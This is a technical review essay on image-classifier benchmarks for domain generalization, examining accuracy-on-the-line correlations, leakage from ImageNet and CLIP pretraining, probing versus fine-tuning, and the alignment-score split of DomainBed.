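A search through thousands of images can find a pattern by luck. With only ten models, one could pick the images that the five weakest happened to get right and the five strongest got wrong. Accuracy on those images would correlate negatively with model strength, but the correlation would disappear once someone trained ten more models.

To guard against this, the OODSelect study splits the models at random, using 60% for the search, 20% to choose between versions of the search and 20% to compute the final correlations. The negative values in the table were therefore computed on models that had no influence on the search. A stricter version keeps each family of architectures on one side of the split. This changes the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion for the X-rays.

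The study also compares the selected images with random ones and with those most models get wrong. The correlation stays positive for random selections and is mostly near zero for small selections of the hardest images, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result.

OODSelect splits the models but not the images, so the same images serve for the search and for the final correlations. This is fine for the claim that such a group exists within the L46 photos, but a biologist can't use it to predict which new photos from L46 will belong to the group. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* does check its result on new images. The drop from its hardest pairing is 7.4 points on the images used to choose it and 6.6 on new ones, so most of that effect was real. (The second figure comes from 14 classifiers instead of 18, so the two are not exactly comparable.) OODSelect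 would need something similar, such as a rule that picks out the problem images in advance.

Wrong labels could also produce a reversed line. On an ambiguous VLCS scene labelled "car", for example, a better model might answer "person" more often and lose accuracy. The comparison with the hardest images doesn't fully exclude this, because an image that weak models get "right" by accident is not among the hardest. The study's results for vision-language models, which can classify images without training on the benchmark, are some evidence against it. Wrong labels should have hurt the better vision-language models too, but these models did better on the selected images. The weakest correlation was 0.84 on Terra Incognita and 0.78 on PACS. On VLCS, where images with several right answers seem most likely, it was 0.62, so labels may be part of the explanation there.

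The evidence about what the selected images have in common is mixed. In Terra Incognita, the selected examples shown are animals partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the images left out include centred bobcats in daylight. That fits a model that learned to rely on daylight. Among the X-rays, a group of conditions affecting the lining of the lung is somewhat more common in the selection than overall (68% against 61%). But automatic descriptions of the selections were poor, including "extreme weather conditions" for the PACS sketches and "x-ray or radiographic" for the everyday photos in VLCS, and the paper calls this approach unreliable. Selections of different sizes also overlap more than expected by chance, which shows that the search is stable but not that spurious correlations are the cause.

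The preprint's abstract says that the positive correlation is "often an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples. The version published at NeurIPS 2025 says that it "can be" one, a weaker claim that fits the evidence better.

### Four patterns, and the apparent conflict over PACS

Three years before the audit of DomainBed and WILDS, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, had already found that a line is only one of several possibilities. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on 172 pairs of training and test distributions and saw four patterns:

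- a rising line, where in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy
- a vertical line, where models with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy differ widely on the test domain
- a flat line near zero, where nothing learned in training transfers
- a cloud with no clear trend

None of the pairs showed a falling line. Those from PACS and VLCS showed rising or vertical lines, while those from Terra Incognita showed flat lines or scattered points. These results seem to conflict with the correlations of 0.81 for PACS and 0.89 for Terra Incognita.

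The experiments differ in ways that probably explain most of the conflict. Wenzel and colleagues trained on one domain at a time and always started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. In most of the cases where their plots were vertical, the in-distribution accuracies were close to 100%. The OODSelect study trained on three domains together, and its models range from AlexNet to recent transformers, some pretrained and some trained from scratch. Weak models have low accuracy both in and out of distribution, so including them widens the range of the plot, and a near-vertical strip of good models can then form the upper end of a rising line.

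A standard formula shows how large this effect can be. If two quantities have correlation $R$, and the spread of one of them shrinks to a fraction $k$ of its original size while the scatter around the line stays the same, the new correlation is

$$R' = \frac{kR}{\sqrt{1 - R^2 + k^2R^2}}$$

With $R = 0.81$ and $k = 0.25$, this gives about 0.33. So models with a quarter of the spread in in-distribution accuracy could show almost no linear trend on the same PACS images. The same may be true of Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues found a wide vertical scatter and the later study found a Pearson correlation of 0.80 for hospital 5. The Spearman correlation for that hospital is only 0.48, which is closer to Miller and colleagues' result.

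Wenzel and colleagues considered whether the vertical lines meant only that the training domains were too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. They doubted it, because the networks that did best out of distribution differed from one pair to another, apparently at random. The vertical pattern matters more than the overall correlation when choosing among several good networks, because in-distribution accuracy on PACS can rule out the bad networks without identifying the best of the good ones.

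*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found falling lines on several real datasets, meaning that models with better in-distribution performance did worse out of distribution. The OODSelect paper attributes this result to a more diverse selection of models, which is consistent with the pattern depending on the models as well as the data.

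Label noise can also affect the line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy when models are trained on Colored MNIST with few wrong labels, but falls when many labels are wrong. On a modified set of satellite images, the falling line becomes a rising one if training stops before the networks have fitted the wrong labels. Whether a benchmark passes the test for a line could therefore depend on the training procedure.

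### Misspecified for what purpose

Calling a benchmark "misspecified" assumes that it is supposed to test reliance on spurious correlations. PACS and Terra Incognita can have other uses. A biologist who wants to recognise raccoons at a new camera needs to know how accurate the classifier will be there, and it makes sense to use background cues if they help at such cameras. Recognising objects across styles, as PACS requires, is difficult whether or not any correlation reverses. For purposes like these, Wenzel and colleagues advise maximising in-distribution accuracy, because they never found that doing so systematically lowered accuracy elsewhere.

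One could even argue that a correlation that holds across all the test data isn't spurious. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* argues that a cue can help on average and still fail particular people. For example, an association between gender and occupation may hold in both the training and the test data because the same bias shaped both. A recommendation system that uses it may score well overall while serving some users badly. This is a good reason to report results for subgroups, but overall accuracy is still a valid measure of average performance.

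The criticism does apply when someone uses these datasets to judge a method such as IRM. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen and Koyejo recommend preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line for this purpose. That can only be a first filter, because a benchmark also passes if out-of-distribution accuracy stays flat or varies without a pattern as in-distribution accuracy rises, and neither result shows that a spurious correlation caused the errors.

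It is also unclear whether datasets built to contain spurious correlations test reliance on them. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares methods by their accuracy on the worst-performing group of images. The best method on Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto backgrounds of land or water, is the second-worst on NICO++, and scores on the two datasets are negatively correlated across methods. The methods differ about as much on one dataset as on the other, so the mismatch isn't simply due to one dataset having become too easy.

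## What ImageNet pretraining reveals about the test domains

Almost every published score on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home comes from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues started from an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Yu and colleagues recount that later papers kept pretraining on ImageNet so that results would stay comparable, even as the network changed to ResNet-18 and then ResNet-50.

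The datasets are too small to train a network well without pretraining. With sketch as the test domain and a fifth of the other images set aside for validation, PACS leaves about 4,850 images to train on. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) trained a ResNet-50 on similarly small datasets, with and without ImageNet pretraining. On VOC2007, one of the sources of VLCS, they had about 5,000 training images, and pretraining raised mean average precision from 64.9 to 85.7. On Caltech-101, another source, it raised accuracy from 65.6% to 91.8%. Both tests used new images from the same collection as the training images, so unseen domains can't explain these gaps.

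Photographs are hardly an unseen domain for a network pretrained on ImageNet, a problem that Yu and colleagues call leakage of test information.

### Linear probing against fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues looked for leakage by comparing two ways of training an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM. Linear probing trains only the last layer, so it relies mostly on the pretrained features. Fine-tuning trains every layer and relies more on the training domains. With enough training data, fine-tuning should be more accurate. They argue that if linear probing does as well or better, the accuracy must come mostly from the pretrained weights.

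| Dataset | Probing | Fine-tuning | Test domains where probing is ahead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 67.3 | 85.3 | photo (0.3) |
| VLCS | 76.0 | 77.1 | VOC2007 (3.7), Caltech101 (0.5) |
| Office-Home | 67.9 | 65.5 | art (2.9), product (3.8), real (4.0) |
| Terra Incognita | 37.6 | 48.1 | L38 (0.2) |
| DomainNet | 32.6 | 41.5 | real (2.9) |
| NICO++ | 74.1 | 76.1 | grass (0.6), outdoor (0.3) |

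Probing outperforms fine-tuning on 10 of the 28 test domains, though by less than one point on five of them. Nearly all ten consist of photographs, which is consistent with leakage from ImageNet. But probing doesn't lead on every photographic domain. Fine-tuning is ahead by more than ten points on average on Terra Incognita, which contains only photographs, and by eight points on LabelMe.

Yu and colleagues then froze the first one, two or three of the network's four blocks of layers and fine-tuned the rest. Test accuracy rose with the number of frozen blocks on VOC2007, Office-Home's art and real domains, and DomainNet's real domain. These are four of the five domains where probing clearly beats fine-tuning, so accuracy was bound to be higher with every block frozen than with none. The experiment adds that the change between these two extremes is gradual.

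They also measured how far each domain lies from ImageNet, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). This runs two sets of images through a standard network, itself trained on ImageNet, and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The table sets the distances that Yu and colleagues report beside probing's advantage, expressed as a share of the fine-tuning accuracy.

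| Test domain | FID to ImageNet | Advantage of probing |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real | 57 | +5.4% |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | +4.7% |
| Office-Home, product | 78 | +5.1% |
| Office-Home, clipart | 92 | −1.7% |
| PACS, photo | 104 | +0.4% |
| PACS, art painting | 128 | −16.7% |
| PACS, cartoon | 149 | −33.1% |
| PACS, sketch | 210 | −40.5% |

The two columns have a rank correlation of −0.95, which is surprisingly strong for eight domains, but FID doesn't measure only style. It places the photos in PACS further from ImageNet than the clipart in Office-Home, probably because PACS has only seven classes. Comparisons within one dataset are safer, and the pattern holds there too, except that Office-Home's art and product domains swap places.

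### What changes with self-supervised weights

Self-supervised pretraining uses ImageNet's images but not its labels. MoCo and SimCLR, for example, train a network to recognise when two altered images come from the same picture. If the labels are an important part of the leak, probing's advantage should shrink with these weights. The Office-Home averages below are from Yu and colleagues. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, not a ResNet.

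| Network | Pretraining | Probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | labels | 62.3 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-50 | labels | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 11.8 | 34.2 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR-v2 | 7.5 | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo-v3 | 61.0 | 68.0 |

Probing wins with all three sets of supervised weights and loses with all five self-supervised sets. Yu and colleagues conclude that removing labels from pretraining helps but changing the network does not, so they recommend self-supervised weights for comparing methods.

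The results on the other datasets are less consistent. On VLCS, the ViT pretrained with labels scores 73.0 with probing and 79.5 with fine-tuning. With VOC2007 as the test domain, its scores are 66.0 and 77.9, whereas both ResNets scored higher there with probing. If higher scores with probing were a sign of leakage, these results would imply that labelled ImageNet photos leak information about VOC2007 to a ResNet but not to a ViT, which is hard to believe.

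Some of the probing scores also look too low to be a fair measure of the features. SimCLR-v2 gets 7.5% on 65 classes, where guessing would give about 1.5%, but fine-tuning from the same weights gives 53.8%. This may be because DomainBed's learning rates, which suit fine-tuning, are too small to train a new last layer on such features.

### Leaked information or damaged features

Another explanation for why probing wins is that fine-tuning makes good features worse. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that this happens in simple linear networks, and an example with two input features is enough to show how.

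Suppose the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$ and the network outputs $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where $v$ is the last layer and $b_1, b_2$ are the earlier layers. Pretraining has produced the perfect feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The input $x_2$ is always zero in the training domains but not in the test domain.

Linear probing keeps $b_1$ and $b_2$ fixed and finds $v = 1$, which is right everywhere. Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, but it never changes $b_2$, because the gradient for $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of −1. Training stops when $v b_1 = 1$, which happens at

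$$b_1 \approx 1.27, \qquad v \approx 0.79$$

The network now fits the training domains perfectly, but for the test input $(0, 1)$ it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. This error comes from fine-tuning rather than pretraining, because the last layer adjusted to features that had changed for the training inputs but not for the others. If fine-tuning starts from $v = 1$, the value that probing finds, there is no error to correct, so the features and the last layer stay the same.

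This suggests a remedy: probe first, then fine-tune from the result. Kumar and colleagues tried all three procedures on ten distribution shifts.

| Procedure | In-distribution average | Out-of-distribution average | DomainNet, trained on sketches, tested on three other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 |

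The 25-point gap between the first and last rows of the DomainNet column is hard to explain by leakage. Both procedures start from the same pretrained weights and train every layer on the same sketches, so any leaked information was available to both. The gap comes from how they initialise the last layer. The size of probing's lead over ordinary fine-tuning therefore can't measure how much information leaked.

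Kumar and colleagues also varied the quality of the features. On Living-17, which tests recognition of animals from unfamiliar subgroups, probing beat fine-tuning by 82.2% to 77.8% with MoCo-v2 features but lost by 66% to 71% with weaker MoCo-v1 features. Neither network was pretrained with labels, so probing can win without leaked labels, and better features can change which method wins. This weakens the argument from Office-Home, where the self-supervised features were also weaker than the supervised ones.

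When Kornblith and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-50 on VOC2007, fine-tuning beat a classifier on fixed features by 85.7 to 83.5, so further training still helped after ImageNet pretraining. The fixed-feature classifier does better when VOC2007 is the unseen domain and the training images come from the other three collections. This suggests that adapting to those collections hurts performance on VOC2007, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two tests use different classes and measures. On Caltech-101, fixed features were slightly ahead even without a change of domain, by 92.7 to 91.8.

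Feature damage alone can't explain these results, however, because Kumar and colleagues assume that the pretrained features are good for the test images. They note that one way to get such features is to pretrain on data that covers both the training and test distributions. A large shift isn't enough for probing to win, since it loses by 31 points on Sketch, the most unusual domain in PACS, presumably because features learned from photographs don't suit line drawings.

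When probing beats fine-tuning, the best interpretation is that the pretrained features already suit the test domain and that fine-tuning on the training domains made them less suitable. Yu and colleagues' distances to ImageNet are good evidence for the first point. Measuring how much of the accuracy comes from exposure to similar images would require removing those images from the pretraining set, pretraining again to the same general quality, and comparing the results.

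### How the ranking of methods moves

Yu and colleagues reran ten methods with self-supervised weights. They also trained from scratch on DomainNet and NICO++, the only two datasets they considered large enough. The ten methods include SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of the training run; Fishr, which matches gradient variance across domains; and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

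The table gives each method's average accuracy minus ERM's. The first three columns cover PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, NICO++ and DomainNet, and the last covers only the two large datasets.

| Method | ResNet-50, labels | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 | ResNet-50, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | +3.3 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +5.2 |
| CORAL | +1.3 | +2.1 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Fishr | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
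| SagNet | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Mixup | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +5.5 |
| RSC | −0.6 | +2.2 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| GroupDRO | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| IRM | −2.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| MMD | −3.8 | +0.2 | −4.8 | −0.4 |

With MoCo-v2 pretraining, RSC rises from seventh place to second and Fishr falls from third to eighth. Yu and colleagues argue that such changes suggest the usual protocol may rank methods wrongly. SWAD's lead is the most stable result, which suggests that SWAD helps regardless of the pretrained weights used.

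Many of the other changes in rank come from small changes in score. Fishr fell five places by going from 0.6 points above ERM to 0.3 below. SagNet's published fall from fourth to ninth is partly due to an arithmetic error. The summary lists its Office-Home average as 59.2, but its four domain scores average 61.2. The table above uses the corrected figure, which puts SagNet seventh.

Besides the pretraining, Yu and colleagues changed several other things for the new runs. They halved the number of hyperparameter trials, trained three times as long on DomainNet, and tested on two unseen domains at once on the larger datasets. They also changed the range of one MMD setting because the training loss would not fall otherwise. MMD's DomainNet score then rose from 23.4 to 39.3 with MoCo-v2, which accounts for most of its rise from tenth place to fifth. It's difficult to say how much of any other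 method's change in rank came from the pretrained weights.

Yu and colleagues argue for self-supervised weights mainly because the resulting rankings are closer to the from-scratch ranking. The rank correlation is 0.26 for supervised weights, 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3. With only ten methods, none of these reaches the roughly 0.65 needed for significance at the 5% level. On just the two datasets that both rankings share, MoCo-v2's correlation falls to 0.49, while the supervised one stays at 0.26. These results support the argument, but only weakly.

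The paper's text also puts SWAD first in every ranking, including from scratch, but in its results Mixup is slightly ahead there, with 46.7 to SWAD's 46.4. Mixup's gain comes mostly from NICO++, where it beats ERM by 58.8 to 49.1. With pretrained weights, its lead over ERM on that dataset is at most 2.2 points. Blending images seems to help a network learn all its features from limited data, which is different from helping it carry good features over to a new domain.

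### Looking for the same images

The simplest kind of leak would be a test image that is also in ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues searched for such duplicates with a trained detector that they set to flag doubtful cases, so their counts are close to a worst case.

| Source of VLCS | Duplicates in training part | Duplicates in test part | Share of collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 46 of 5,011 | 38 of 4,952 | 0.8% |
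| Caltech-101 | 28 of 3,060 | 21 of 6,084 | 0.5% |

VLCS uses only part of each collection. Even if it included every duplicate, they would make up 2.5% of its VOC2007 images and 3.5% of its Caltech images. The duplicates also can't easily explain why probing beats fine-tuning, since both start from weights trained on the same duplicates.

A test image that also appears in the training data can lower a model's score as well as raise it. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) examines 789 ImageNet validation images that also occur in the training set. A ResNet-50 correctly classified all 11 images whose two labels matched, but only 29% of the 778 whose labels differed, compared with 80% of the whole validation set. Similarly, a photo of a woman with her terrier might be labelled "person" in VLCS but with the dog's breed in ImageNet, in which case having memorised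 the photo during pretraining would not help.

PACS could have a larger overlap with ImageNet. Some of its photos come from Sketchy, which probably took its photos from ImageNet, so many of them may have been in the pretraining data. Neither Kornblith and colleagues nor Ramos and colleagues checked this, though it would take little work because the photo domain has only 1,670 images. The result would affect whether "photo" can be called an unseen domain, but it would hardly change the comparison of methods, because ERM already gets about 97% on that domain.

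### What each choice of weights can show

One can also object that none of this is a fault, because nobody who needs a classifier would throw away a good pretrained network, and a test without one measures something nobody will use. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) argues that using a pretrained model brings its entire training set into development, which makes it hard to call a test domain unseen. But it also argues that a face recognition system that had already seen everyone in the world would not need to generalise to new people, and its users would be happy with it.

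That defence works as long as the pretraining data covers the domain where people will use the classifier. Yu and colleagues point to medicine, where cost and privacy limit how much varied data anyone can collect. A good score on Office-Home's real photos is weak evidence that a classifier will work on scans from a new hospital, because ImageNet contains many such photos but hardly any medical scans.

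The choice of pretrained weights therefore depends on what a paper claims. Supervised ImageNet weights are fine for showing that a method and a backbone work well together on photos or clipart. Results with them can't show whether the method learned something general from the training domains or just preserved the pretrained features better, though the difference may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate classifier.

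Self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet doesn't use labels, so the model has to learn the link between images and class names from the training domains. But it has still been trained on photographs. Probing with MoCo-v2 gets 91.9% on PACS photos and 32.7% on sketches, so a score on the photo domain still depends heavily on ImageNet.

Training from scratch makes results easiest to attribute, since the network learns only from the training domains, but it is less realistic. On NICO++, ERM gets 49.1% from scratch and 77.5% with supervised weights, and CORAL beats ERM with pretrained weights but trails it without them. Backbones trained on web images, such as CLIP, are at the other extreme. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) describes the standard benchmarks as too easy for these backbones, possibly because the pretraining data already contained the test images.

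## Test domains that web-scale pretraining has already covered

ImageNet pretraining exposes a network to many photographs but very few drawings. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on hundreds of millions of web images and their accompanying text. The web contains many sketches, clip art images and paintings, and the caption of a drawn horse will often include the word "horse". CLIP may therefore recognise the PACS classes in all four PACS styles before an experimenter gives it any PACS images. This is called domain contamination, which means that the pretraining data contains the test domain's style, or even its images.

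CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, an embedding. Training moves an image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify images "zero-shot", without further training. The user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a horse" for each class, and CLIP picks the sentence closest to the image. Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance*, set out the calculation. It starts from the cosine $s_k = \cos\langle I, T_k\rangle$ between the embedding $I$ of the image and the embedding $T_k$ of the sentence for class $k$. The probability of class $c$ is

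$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 0.01$. Small differences matter a lot here. If the cosine for "horse" is 0.02 higher than the cosine for "dog", CLIP considers "horse" about seven times as likely ($e^2$).

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, measured how the two kinds of pretraining data differ. They removed near-copies from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, to get LAION-200M. They then used classifiers to count the natural pictures and the renditions (drawings, paintings and the like).

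| | LAION-200M | ImageNet training set |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 199.7 million | 1.28 million |
| Natural | 60.7% | 89.2% |
| Ambiguous | 25.4% | 9.6% |
| Renditions | 13.9% | 1.2% |
| Renditions, strict count | 7.9% | 0.4% |

That is roughly 28 million renditions, compared with 15,000 in ImageNet. Those 15,000 hardly matter, since ResNet-50s trained on a version of ImageNet without them did about as well on drawings as ResNet-50s trained on equally large samples of the full dataset.

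### Which datasets are near their ceiling

The table shows average accuracies with leave-one-domain-out testing. The first column of numbers is for Yu and colleagues' ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with ERM. The next two are from Li, Min and colleagues, who compare methods on a mid-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16. The last column is a rough ceiling from *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* by Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, on 80% of the data from every domain, including the test domain.

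| Dataset | ResNet-50, ERM | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, best fine-tuned | OpenCLIP, trained on the test domain too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.3 | 96.2 | 97.6 | 97.2 |
| VLCS | 77.1 | 81.8 | 86.4 | 87.9 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 | 82.4 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 48.1 | 33.8 | 60.9 | 92.4 |
| DomainNet | 41.5 | 56.2 | 63.4 | 70.4 |

PACS and Office-Home have reached this ceiling, and VLCS is within two points of it. The ceiling isn't a strict limit, because fine-tuning can damage good features even when the test domain is part of the training data. Larger CLIP models also score higher, so Office-Home still has some room for improvement. But on PACS, CLIP gets 96.2% without using the training domains, and the best fine-tuning method adds only 1.4 points, so any benefit to sketches from training on paintings and cartoons has to show up in those 1.4 points.

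Average accuracy on DomainNet obscures large differences between domains. Zero-shot CLIP gets 82.9% on real photos and 13.7% on the quickdraw doodles, and the best fine-tuned score on the doodles is 24.6%.

Terra Incognita is the clear exception. Zero-shot CLIP does worse there than the old ResNet-50, and slightly worse than always guessing the most common animal at each camera, which would average about 37%. Fine-tuning adds 27 points but still leaves CLIP more than 30 points behind the model trained on the test camera. CLIP's training data presumably includes many pictures of raccoons, but probably few dark, distant shots from a camera strapped to a tree.

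Comparisons using backbones this strong also need zero-shot accuracy as a baseline alongside ERM. In Teterwak and colleagues' runs, OpenCLIP scores 97.0 on PACS zero-shot but only 85.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, so a method that left the network unchanged would beat ERM by almost 12 points. Li, Min and colleagues report 96.7 for ERM on PACS, using a learning rate ten times lower and mixing the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. They also start from OpenAI's CLIP instead of OpenCLIP, though the two have similar zero-shot scores.

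### The alignment hypothesis

Teterwak and colleagues wanted to find out whether methods are getting better or just starting from better networks. They first tested an existing idea, that a model does well on an image if its pretraining data contains a similar one. They found each test image's nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, and some of these neighbours were exact copies. When they split the test images by this similarity, models scored only about six points higher on average on the images with closer neighbours, and on VLCS they scored lower on those images.

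They proposed the alignment hypothesis instead: a fine-tuned model will do well on an image if, and only if, the pretrained network had already placed that image close to the name of its class. Their measure is the cosine from the formula above, taken for the correct class before any fine-tuning:

$$\text{AlignmentScore} = \cos\langle I, T_{\text{correct class}}\rangle$$

Accuracy after fine-tuning rises steeply with this score, from almost zero for the lowest values to nearly perfect for high ones. They used it to divide the five natural-image datasets in DomainBed:

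- below 0.15: discarded, because many of the labels are wrong
- 0.15 to 0.21: DomainBed-OOP ("out-of-pretraining")
- 0.21 to 0.40: DomainBed-IP ("in-pretraining")
- above 0.40: discarded, because the image often contains the class name as written text

Teterwak and colleagues set the cut at 0.21, where accuracy starts to improve markedly, though they admit the choice is somewhat subjective. The split applies only to testing, so every method trains on the full training domains.

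Several of the compared methods are designed to keep the model close to the pretrained network. MIRO keeps the features similar to CLIP's, attention tuning retrains only the attention layers, VL2V-SD trains the network to reproduce a blend of CLIP's image and text outputs, and CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones. SWAD and MPA average the weights over the course of training, and SAGM searches for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. All scores are averages over the five datasets.

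| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 72.0 | 47.7 | 66.3 |
| SAGM | 73.2 | 46.9 | 67.3 |
| Attention tuning | 78.4 | 51.8 | 72.7 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| VL2V-SD | 81.6 | 53.7 | 74.9 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
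| MIRO + SWAD | 83.6 | 55.3 | 77.0 |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Every method scores at least 24 points lower on the out-of-pretraining part than on the in-pretraining part. CLIPood, the best method overall, does no better there than the older combination of MIRO and MPA. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly use pretrained features and learn few new ones from the training domains.

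On a more favourable reading of the same table, training helped more where the pretrained network was weak. CLIPood gains 5.7 points over zero-shot OpenCLIP on the in-pretraining part and 9.0 on the out-of-pretraining part. On PACS, CLIPood corrected 62 of the zero-shot model's 160 errors on out-of-pretraining images and misclassified 15 of the 905 images that the zero-shot model had got right. On the in-pretraining part, it corrected 70 errors and introduced 179. The methods do learn something from the training domains, but not nearly enough to match a model trained on the test domain.

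### Unseen images or just hard ones

The alignment score behind the name "out-of-pretraining" measures whether the network already associates an image with its label, not whether the pretraining data contained similar images. Teterwak and colleagues say explicitly that they make no assumption about why it does or doesn't. A low score could come from an unfamiliar style, a tiny object, an awkward class name or a wrong label. The comparison with image similarity is also lopsided, because only the alignment score uses the label. A photo of a dog labelled "chair" will have low alignment however many photos of dogs CLIP was trained on.

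Some images in the out-of-pretraining set are mislabelled. Teterwak and colleagues inspected up to 100 images per dataset in each range of scores. They judged 23% of the labels wrong in Terra Incognita, 12% in Office-Home, 11% in DomainNet, 3% in VLCS and none in PACS for scores between 0.15 and 0.20, which cover most of the out-of-pretraining range. (Some of the Terra Incognita labels may be right, since biologists used clearer frames from the same burst to label unclear ones.) The lower cut-off also discards many correctly labelled images. It removes 12.4% of VLCS, although at most a third of the labels in any discarded range were wrong.

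Many other images in the set are difficult. Alignment rises with the size of the object in every dataset except Terra Incognita. The low-scoring cars in SUN09 are often small details in pictures of historical buildings, and low-scoring beds in Office-Home tend to appear in pictures of whole bedrooms. The class mix also changes. People dominate the out-of-pretraining parts of PACS and VLCS, while markers and toys dominate that of Office-Home. The wording of the label may explain the result for people, since a web caption is more likely to contain "bride" or "footballer" than "person".

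As a rough check, the model trained on the test domain should do equally well on both parts if the images are hard only because their domain is new. The table shows how many points lower each model scores on the out-of-pretraining part than on the in-pretraining part.

| Dataset | CLIPood | Trained on the test domain too |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 45.0 | 32.8 |
| Office-Home | 27.0 | 26.6 |
| PACS | 10.5 | 4.9 |
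| Terra Incognita | 43.6 | 10.2 |
| VLCS | 11.8 | 1.4 |
| Average | 27.6 | 15.2 |

On Office-Home the two losses are nearly the same, so the split seems only to separate easy images from hard or mislabelled ones. On Terra Incognita and VLCS, most of CLIPood's loss disappears once the model can train on the test domain. Over all five datasets, slightly more than half of the loss remains. Some of that could still come from weak pretraining, because the model trained on the test domain also started from OpenCLIP.

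A test with other backbones is hard to interpret for the same reason. DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, scores 97.1 and 85.0 on the two parts of PACS, close to OpenCLIP's 98.1 and 87.8 with the same method. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to similar pretraining images from the web. The same pattern would appear if the out-of-pretraining images were hard for any network.

DomainBed-OOP is still useful as a test set that modern backbones have not solved. Finding out what exposure to a style contributes requires controlling the pretraining data.

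### Training CLIP without drawings

Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, mainly by texture. Pictures with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and pictures with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and set the thresholds so that, on a validation set, 98% of the images accepted into a category belonged there. With these strict thresholds, the classifier for natural images found only about 41% of the natural images, and the one for renditions found about 35% of the renditions. This produced two clean datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million.

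They also cleaned the test sets and found that DomainNet's images don't always match their domain names. In the samples they labelled, 111 of 1,000 "real" images were renditions, and 101 of 1,000 "paintings" were natural pictures.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each, varying only the mixture. The accuracies below are zero-shot averages on the cleaned ImageNet-style and DomainNet test sets.

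| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural, 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural, 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

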